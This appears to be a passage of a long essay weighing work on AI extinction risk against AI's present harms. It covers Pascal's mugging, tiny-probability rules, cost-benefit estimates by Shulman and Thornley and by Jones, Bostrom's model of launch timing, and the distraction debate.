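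Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, therefore replaces the magic with extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery whose beer they are drinking also makes the only vaccine, and it needs £2 more to pay its electricity bill. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real, and gives one more pint a one in a million chance of making the difference if it is. With 10^16 lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves 10 lives in expectation. Even if there is a 99% chance that something else ends humanity later, the pint saves a tenth of a life. (The stranger says this is worth 200 happy days, but at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it is 2,000.)

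The stranger adds that every choice is like this. Driving to one shop instead of another might cause a crash with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. One could tell an equally odd story about the other shop, but the two probabilities won't be exactly equal, so Pascal's descendant will have to spend his life working out which choice is least likely to end humanity.

In surveys, AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at several per cent, and even sceptical forecasters put it above one in a thousand. Both estimates are far higher than the one in a billion chance of the stranger's plague. However, a small donation towards preventing an AI catastrophe is like the £2 in the story, because it is also very unlikely to make the difference.

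### Ignoring small chances

The oldest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter about a gambling puzzle, in which a game has infinite expected value although most players win little. The naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. A healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying today, so Buffon thought we could ignore any chance that small. The philosopher Condorcet argued similarly for 1 in 144,768.

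More recently, the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people who maximize expected value in cases like the mugging will almost certainly end up poor and get nothing in return. He would round very small probabilities down to zero, however much is at stake. He doesn't think there is one correct threshold, and would let each person choose a reasonable one.

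A rule to ignore probabilities below some threshold is hard to apply consistently, because we can make almost any probability small by describing the event in more detail. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a post on a forum for effective altruists about a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives the example of extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055, which has a probability far below any threshold. The probability of extinction by a pandemic this century is well above most thresholds. But if we split the century into days and the pandemics into individual viruses, each possibility would be improbable enough to ignore, and we would ignore them all. Nobody has given a principled reason to choose one level of detail over another.

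A more careful version, called tail discounting, avoids this problem. It orders all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Suppose the slice is 1% and extinction is the worst possible outcome. If extinction has a 5% chance, four of those percentage points still count. If it has a 0.5% chance, it is ignored entirely. Kosonen thinks extinction would usually still count, because there is a real chance of a future with so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction, and that future would take up some of the ignored slice.

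She also considers someone who gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds because they seem too improbable. Assuming 11 billion people living 80 years each, $10,000 of AI safety work would save more lives than the 2.5 that bednets would save, even if humanity lasted only three more centuries. This result is no more certain than Greaves and MacAskill's guesses about AI, on which it relies, but it suggests that ignoring the improbable futures doesn't by itself defeat the argument.

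### The price of caution

The mugging makes expected value look absurd, but rules that avoid the mugging have absurd results too. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and its owner dies that night.

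There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept every exchange, as "reckless" theories recommend. The second is to refuse an exchange at some point, even if the devil offered to multiply the years by a trillion instead of ten. Theories that recommend this are called "timid", and they include rules that ignore small probabilities and rules that put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

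Timidity looks more reasonable in the last exchanges than it does in general. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. The new plan is obviously better. She makes 1,000 changes of this kind in all, and each one multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten and lowers the number saved in the rare bad case by one. The final plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that the final plan is no better than the original, even though every change improved it.

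A ceiling on value also makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. If the universe already contains enough happy people in other galaxies, it is near the ceiling, and saving a million lives here adds almost nothing. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) similarly objects that the number of people who lived well in ancient Egypt should not decide whether a donor today buys bednets or funds a long shot. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) adds that if we value outcomes by adding up well-being, a ceiling can make us choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

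Wilkinson prefers to accept "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a certain modest one. His example is a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds, it might allow happy minds to exist forever. Under fanaticism, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson also feels that this is wrong, but he distrusts the feeling because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

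That experiment is as good a reason to distrust the probabilities as it is to distrust our feelings about such cases. If people can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, nobody can tell whether their confidence in positronium computers is 10^-20 or 10^-40, a difference that changes the expected value by a factor of 10^20. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks fanatical verdicts look like an obvious counterexample to expected value theory and wants to replace it with a moderate theory.

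Beckstead and Thomas don't side with Wilkinson. They find that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good, and that these theories conflict with some very plausible principles. Greaves and MacAskill themselves call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They tentatively conclude that it doesn't fail this way, because the alternatives seem to have drawbacks that are too serious. Nobody has yet found a rule without serious drawbacks, and the mugging alone isn't enough reason to abandon expected value.

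### Which probability is tiny?

The objection about small probabilities concerns the chance that a particular law, grant or donation prevents extinction. That chance may be tiny even if the risk that AI will kill everyone is several per cent. The table gives the chance of prevention for an extinction risk of 5% and for the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill used as a cautious minimum.

| | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 0.1% |
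|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A law that removes a tenth of the risk prevents it | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion that removes 1% of the risk prevents it | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10,000, with an effect in proportion, prevents it | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 10 billion |

If the risk of extinction is 5%, an effective law and a billion dollars of spending both pass Buffon's test. If the risk is 0.1%, the law just reaches his threshold, while the spending fails his test but passes Condorcet's. A $10,000 donation fails both tests at either level of risk. So a person who ignores small chances could think her government should spend billions on preventing extinction and still see no reason to donate her own money.

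Greaves and MacAskill defend acting on the small chances that governments face by comparing them with everyday risks. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They concede that no everyday decision depends on a chance of one in ten billion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, replies that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it doesn't follow that we should make large sacrifices at those odds. People may also think of wearing a seat belt as a habit, and over half a million miles of driving the risk adds up to about 1 in 1,000.

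The same point about habits applies to donors. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and a large number of defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If everyone ignores small chances, nobody launches anything and the asteroid hits, although launching all of the defences would almost certainly have stopped it. She concludes that we should perhaps consider the chance that everyone's efforts succeed together. A commenter on the summary of her work objected that a donor chooses only her own donation, so if she judges actions by their results, it isn't clear why she should care about the joint effort's chance of success. The objection to Kosonen's reasoning is fair, but the asteroid example still makes ignoring small chances look like a bad rule for anyone to adopt.

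In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) gives a reply that doesn't depend on what other people do. He distinguishes a tiny probability from a tiny change in a moderate one. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without her, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving whether or not a donor gives $10,000, and her gift can make that chance slightly higher. Tarsney thinks the chance looks tiny because we focus on the difference we make, when we should care about how things turn out.

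He then shows that nobody can consistently refuse to trade sure gains for tiny changes in probability. Suppose a charity is certain to save 1,001 lives. It can change its plan to add one life to the number saved in each of 1,000 equally likely situations, but subtract 1,001 from the number in one of them. Someone who always prefers a sure life to a 1 in 1,000 change in the odds will accept this change, and then the same change for each of the other situations in turn. After all 1,000 changes, the charity is certain to save exactly 1,000 lives, one fewer than at the start.

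The sequence becomes very long when the probabilities are very small. A person who ignores only differences below 1 in 10^15 would need about 10^15 steps to get into trouble, and Tarsney admits that this makes the problem less worrying. He recommends a middle position rather than fanaticism. On this view, rationality doesn't always require a preference between a sure good and a tiny change in the odds of a vast one.

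His earlier *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses stochastic dominance to reach a similar position. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Few real options dominate each other in isolation. But we are also very unsure how much good the rest of the world contains, and when Tarsney adds that uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often dominates. It doesn't if its advantage depends on extremely small probabilities of extreme payoffs. A rule against choosing dominated options would therefore require us to follow expected value in ordinary cases, but allow us to refuse the mugger.

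### Caution about risk

Someone who dislikes risk might prefer bednets, because they reliably do some good. Beckstead and Thomas describe risk aversion as preferring to save 10 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 9 or 11. By that standard, a donation that will almost certainly achieve nothing looks like a very bad choice.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing extinction, because it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance of extinction. One project cuts that chance to 4%, which raises the expected value from 95 to 96. A second project instead raises the value of survival to 101.2, for an expected value of 0.95 × 101.2 = 96.1. A risk-neutral donor picks the second project. A common way to represent risk aversion is to take the square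 root of each value before averaging. The first project then scores 0.96 × 10 = 9.60 and the second 0.95 × 10.06 = 9.56, so a risk-averse donor picks the first.

Both kinds of donor are cautious, but the one who prefers bednets wants to be sure that she has made a difference, while the other wants the world to avoid disaster. If the purpose of giving is to help other people, the second attitude makes more sense, because it doesn't matter to the people being helped who deserves the credit.

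But this argument only works if extinction is the worst possible outcome. If there is a serious chance that humanity will survive and create vast amounts of suffering, a risk-averse person must also give that possibility extra weight. If she gives it enough weight, she would prefer extinction, though she could still support work on the goals of AI systems.

### When the probability is a range

Some people prefer known odds to unknown ones. Offered a prize for drawing a ball of a chosen colour, most prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Someone with this preference might fund bednets rather than work to prevent extinction, because trials have measured how many lives bednets save. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the chance of extinction is unknown whether or not anyone gives money, and that trying to lower it doesn't obviously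 make the world's future more uncertain. They also call the preference irrational, though some philosophers defend it.

A person might also give a range instead of a single number, saying that the evidence supports any probability of extinction between, for example, 0.1% and 10% within 20 years. Under one common rule, an option is better only if it is better at every probability in the range. In the illustration with 2 million deaths, the break-even probability was 0.024% if both causes are equally tractable. The whole range is above that, so extinction risk comes first. If present harms are 100 times as tractable, the break-even probability is 2.4%, which falls inside the range, so neither cause is better. If the person also counts 10^16 future lives, extinction risk comes first again.

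Using a range for tractability would make clear verdicts even rarer. If $1 billion might remove between 0.001% and 1% of the risk, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 0.3% to more than 100% for someone who counts only living people and thinks work on present harms does as much good per dollar as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill, who count future people, don't think any reasonable range would include figures low enough to overturn their conclusion, but they say they are less sure of this than of their single best estimate. A donor whose range includes the break-even probability can reasonably fund either cause and has no grounds for saying that someone who chose the other was wrong.

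## Does the case hold if only people alive today count?

Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, approving a measure if citizens would pay more for the extra safety than the measure costs. Shulman and Thornley apply this test to the worst disasters in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and conclude that the United States spends far too little on preventing them, even if future generations don't matter.

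### Putting a price on catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1%. They estimate that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

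They then list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 × 0.1, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
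4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley regard all the inputs to this estimate as cautious. If the cut in risk is instead 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

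The cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, though. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

The package also has little to do with AI. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs. About $300 billion of that is for biosecurity, including $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in rivers and sewage, while up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They think the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing disasters like COVID-19, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. So most of the package could be worth funding even if AI posed no danger.

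If cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion spent on AI risk is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 1 in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending implies that $10 billion would cut it by 1 in 10,000, about six times the reduction needed.

### Why the longtermist argument "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think its best-known argument demands too much for a democratic government to adopt. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Voters would remove a government that acted on this argument, since it might cut pensions and medical care, raise taxes on consumption, pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies,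 and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

Under a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, people would pay little more than their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that also counted future generations, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces the risk by less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

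Someone who counts 10^14 future lives should not be satisfied with a policy that reduces risk "almost as much". If the cheaper policy left even a hundredth of a percentage point of risk that more money could remove, removing it would save 10 billion lives in expectation. The better reason for longtermists to accept the cheaper policy is that voters would reject the more expensive one and, as Shulman and Thornley also argue, citizens owe each other's preferences some respect. Shulman and Thornley would still let longtermists persuade people to pay voluntarily to benefit future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

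### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend on reducing existential risk from AI alone. Jones was struck that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

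His model has one typical person, who receives income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the well-being that comes from consumption, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it for the wait. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

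u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

In words, the person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in extra chance of survival. Jones rearranges this to give the share of income, s, that should go on safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, all of which he considers low, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

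For the full calculation, Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. At baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and at most half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones gives future people no weight, except in one case where he adds a single future generation as large as the present one. The last column of the table corrects a problem with the model's units, explained below.

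| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains | Best share with units corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Baseline, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% | 2.6% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

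### When the best amount is nothing

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it gains. At x = 0, the risk falls at the rate αφδ₀. Jones shows that α is roughly ξT, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. Putting this into the first-order condition, the first dollar isn't worth spending if

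ξT × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is what people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable, and the life that remains after ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption, so willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall below 1 if the initial risk were under a third of 1%, so the threshold is near 0.3%. (Without the approximation for α, it is 0.24%.)

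These results don't fit the paper's own assumptions about costs and benefits. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones gives the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person, so the cut costs more than it is worth. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP, to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only 0.4 years' GDP.

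The discrepancy comes from the units. The model counts ten years of income as one unit but values the rest of a person's life at 120, its value in single-year units. In ten-year units, that life is worth 12. With this correction, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. At baseline the left-hand side is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero, as it would be in most of the simulations. The threshold rises from about 0.3% to about 3% (2.4% without the approximation).

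With the correction, each of Jones's results applies to a risk ten times as high. A 5% risk, the median AI researcher's estimate in 2023, would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%, so the correction doesn't show that the risk is too small to bother with. But Jones's claim that a 1% risk justifies enormous spending, which he repeats in the published chapter, doesn't follow from his assumptions when only living people count. If one future generation also counts, the best amount to spend at baseline rises from nothing to 2.6% of GDP.

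### How much safety does a billion dollars buy?

The argument so far depends on how much risk the money removes. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post about Jones's paper, asked what Jones had assumed about this and suspected that the risk is hard to reduce in practice. Jones's assumption is much more pessimistic than those of other supporters of more spending. The table shows what each assumption implies for $1 billion of spending, with American lives valued at $10 million each and no discounting.

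| Source of the assumption | Fall in risk per $1 billion | Value to living Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, for AI | 1 in 100,000 | $33 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, for a package that is mostly biosecurity | 1 in 400,000 | $4.6 billion |
| Jones, for the first billion spent on AI | 1 in 9 million | $0.4 billion |

The first assumption is about 90 times as optimistic as the last, and we can't test by experiment which is closer to the truth. At these prices, spending $1 billion breaks even for Americans if it lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 3.3 million.

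Jones's formula probably undervalues early spending. It implies that returns diminish noticeably only when spending approaches the scale of a year's GDP, so the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. That is unlikely in a neglected field. In the slides, Jones also makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion is easy to justify. Americans would break even on that if it lowered their risk by 3 in 100,000, or 0.3% of a 1% risk. A reduction of that size is believable, though the spending could easily fail if nobody knows which research will help.

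The price of a life is also doubtful here. Agencies derive it mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, where the added chance of death might be 1 in 10,000. Scaled up to a 1% risk of death, those wages imply that people would pay $100,000 to avoid it, which few could afford. Using this price also means counting extinction as billions of separate deaths, although many people think that losing everyone at once would be worse than the sum of those deaths.

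### Passing the test is not the same as coming first

A project passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs, but passing doesn't show that it should come before other projects that pass. Shulman and Thornley's package could pass, and so could a $1 billion programme that prevents $2 billion of AI-assisted fraud. Their package would save American lives at about $2.2 million each. If we count everyone in the world, it would save 5 million lives at $80,000 each, which is excellent value by road-safety standards but 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

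A donor choosing between the two causes has to compare what the next dollar does in each, as in the break-even formula. AI's present harms come to between $4 billion and $340 billion a year if we value each death at $10 million, wherever it occurs. A $1 billion programme that removed 1% of those harms for ten years would do between $0.4 billion and $34 billion of good. At the same value per life, $1 billion of work on extinction risk would do $9 billion of good on Jones's assumption and $820 billion on Greaves and MacAskill's.

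Extinction risk takes priority across most of those ranges, even when we count only people alive today. But the ranges overlap, and the 1% figure is invented. Someone who shares Jones's pessimism about safety spending and thinks present harms are near the top of their range should put present harms first.

### What living people could gain from AGI

AGI might also make people alive today much richer and cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Someone who counts only these people has to weigh those gains against the risk of extinction.

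In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction is worth taking for such gains. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling, and a person who is already comfortable gains little from consuming more.

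| γ | Largest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists usually favour values of γ above 1. For someone with a γ of 2 who expects only riches from AGI, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, close to the median researcher's estimate of the danger. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to about 7%. Longer life makes much more difference, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person also cares about her total risk of death, whether from cancer or from AI. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, as halving the death rate does in the model, she could accept a risk of more than one in four.

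Caring about future people can justify taking either more or less risk with AI. As Jones gives the future more weight, the risk of extinction he finds acceptable falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result assumes that humanity must use AI now or never. If humanity can wait until AI is safer, later generations can have the longer lives without anyone taking such a large risk, but most of the people who lose by waiting are alive today.

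### How long should we wait?

Bostrom (2026) examines that loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if medicine doesn't improve.

In his simplest model, the average living person has another 40 years to live without superintelligence. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing, and people would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching still increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

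He then allows for a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. If p is the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ a person's yearly chance of dying now and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, then life expectancy is highest with

**Best wait** = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Waiting is not worthwhile if the expression in square brackets is below 1. A similar calculation works for the total view if we replace the chance that an individual dies while waiting with the chance that humanity dies out. Ord's figures imply an existential risk of about 0.07% a year from sources other than AI. The table is based on the assumptions that research lowers the risk of launching by 10% each year, that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers, and that delay itself takes away almost none of the long-run future's value.

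| Risk of launching today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 19 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 32 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 41 years |

On these assumptions, living people do best if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to about 19%, while on the total view it should wait until the risk is about 0.7%. The two differ because, in Bostrom's model, a living person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay, about 36 times the chance that some other danger wipes out humanity. The actual death rate is now only about 0.8% a year, so the table probably understates how long living people should wait, although their death rate will rise as they age. Even at today's rate, about 2 billion people would die during the 32-year wait that is best on the total view. That wait would shrink to 8 years if other dangers posed a 1% chance of extinction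 every year.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) supports a similar conclusion. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and concluded that selfish people should accept an even higher risk.

A person-affecting view therefore supports some ways of reducing extinction risk much more than others. Safety research costs money but needn't delay AGI, so people alive today can benefit from it and still hope for an early cure for ageing. Many of them would lose that chance under a moratorium of several decades. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

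Living people don't all have the same interests either. An 80-year-old can't wait 20 years for a safer launch, but a healthy 10-year-old can. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Would living people take the gamble?

The 97% limit assumes that a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Bostrom concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double the time they have left. When he gives less weight to years added to an already long life, the best wait before launch gets longer. Discounting future years also lengthens the wait if life after launch is no better than life now. If the initial risk is 20%, discounting at 3% a year raises the best wait for people alive today from 8 months to more than two and a half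 years.

In the model, a 90% chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to the certain death of 90% of people, as Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote. Killing nine people in ten would therefore be justified if it let the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so most of us must care about something besides average life expectancy.

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, critics argued that living people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, so a policy that ignores posterity doesn't serve even the living. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences and said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. Both sides have a point, because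 someone who cares somewhat about posterity has enough reason to reject a 97% risk of extinction but may not have enough to accept a 32-year wait.

Another critic pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. If whoever controlled a superintelligence used it to keep everyone else in servitude for 1,400 years, a longer life would be worse than a shorter one. Even a small chance of that could outweigh the hope of a cure for ageing, so people alive today have reason to care about who controls AI as well as whether it kills them.

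The case for hurrying would also be weaker if medicine could slow ageing without AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that we could be confident would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people now alive could then expect to live another 50 years, and they might be better off waiting that long for a safer launch. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has reason to fund research on ageing as well as AI safety, because with slower ageing those people would lose much less by waiting.

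## Does work on extinction risk take away from work on present harms?

Extinction risk and present harms need ranking only if they compete for the same money, people or political attention. Critics of the extinction warnings say that they do, and that extinction risk is drawing these away from present harms. Ball (2026) makes this claim in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) names job losses and the environmental damage from data centres as harms that the warnings distract from.

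### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues put the complaint into the form of an argument, using a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and press reports:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
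2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the rise in funding and the worry about extinction. ChatGPT probably does explain most of the investment. But some leaders of AI companies were warning about extinction before they had companies, which suggests that the worry helped lead them to start those companies.

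Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. They add that warning of extinction gives governments more reason to regulate. They see little sign that companies steer public attention towards future risks. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. The paper also cites a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. This is weaker evidence, since a company can talk publicly about distant dangers and still hide more immediate ones.

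Their main example on legislation covers only one governor in one year. In 2024, Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity, and concern about one danger of AI can lead people to notice others. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. Someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxic language from training data, which might be useless to someone worried about extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which is milder than calling it false. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

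Much of their evidence comes from an essay posted in late 2023 on a forum for effective altruists, whose writer worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction side. The writer looked at how work on present harms had fared since the warnings of that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI summit, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with catastrophic ones. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year.

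The essay also used data on Google searches. After adjusting for general interest in AI, an increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a decrease of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

None of this fully answers the critics, who claim that present harms would have received more attention without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT drew attention to AI in general in 2023, so attention to present harms could have risen that year even if the warnings reduced it. The search analysis tries to account for this, but its author admitted that the model probably leaves out other causes. The executive order is also weak evidence of lasting policy, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

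### Do the warnings change what people worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 comparing people who read warnings about existential risk from AI with similar people who didn't. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

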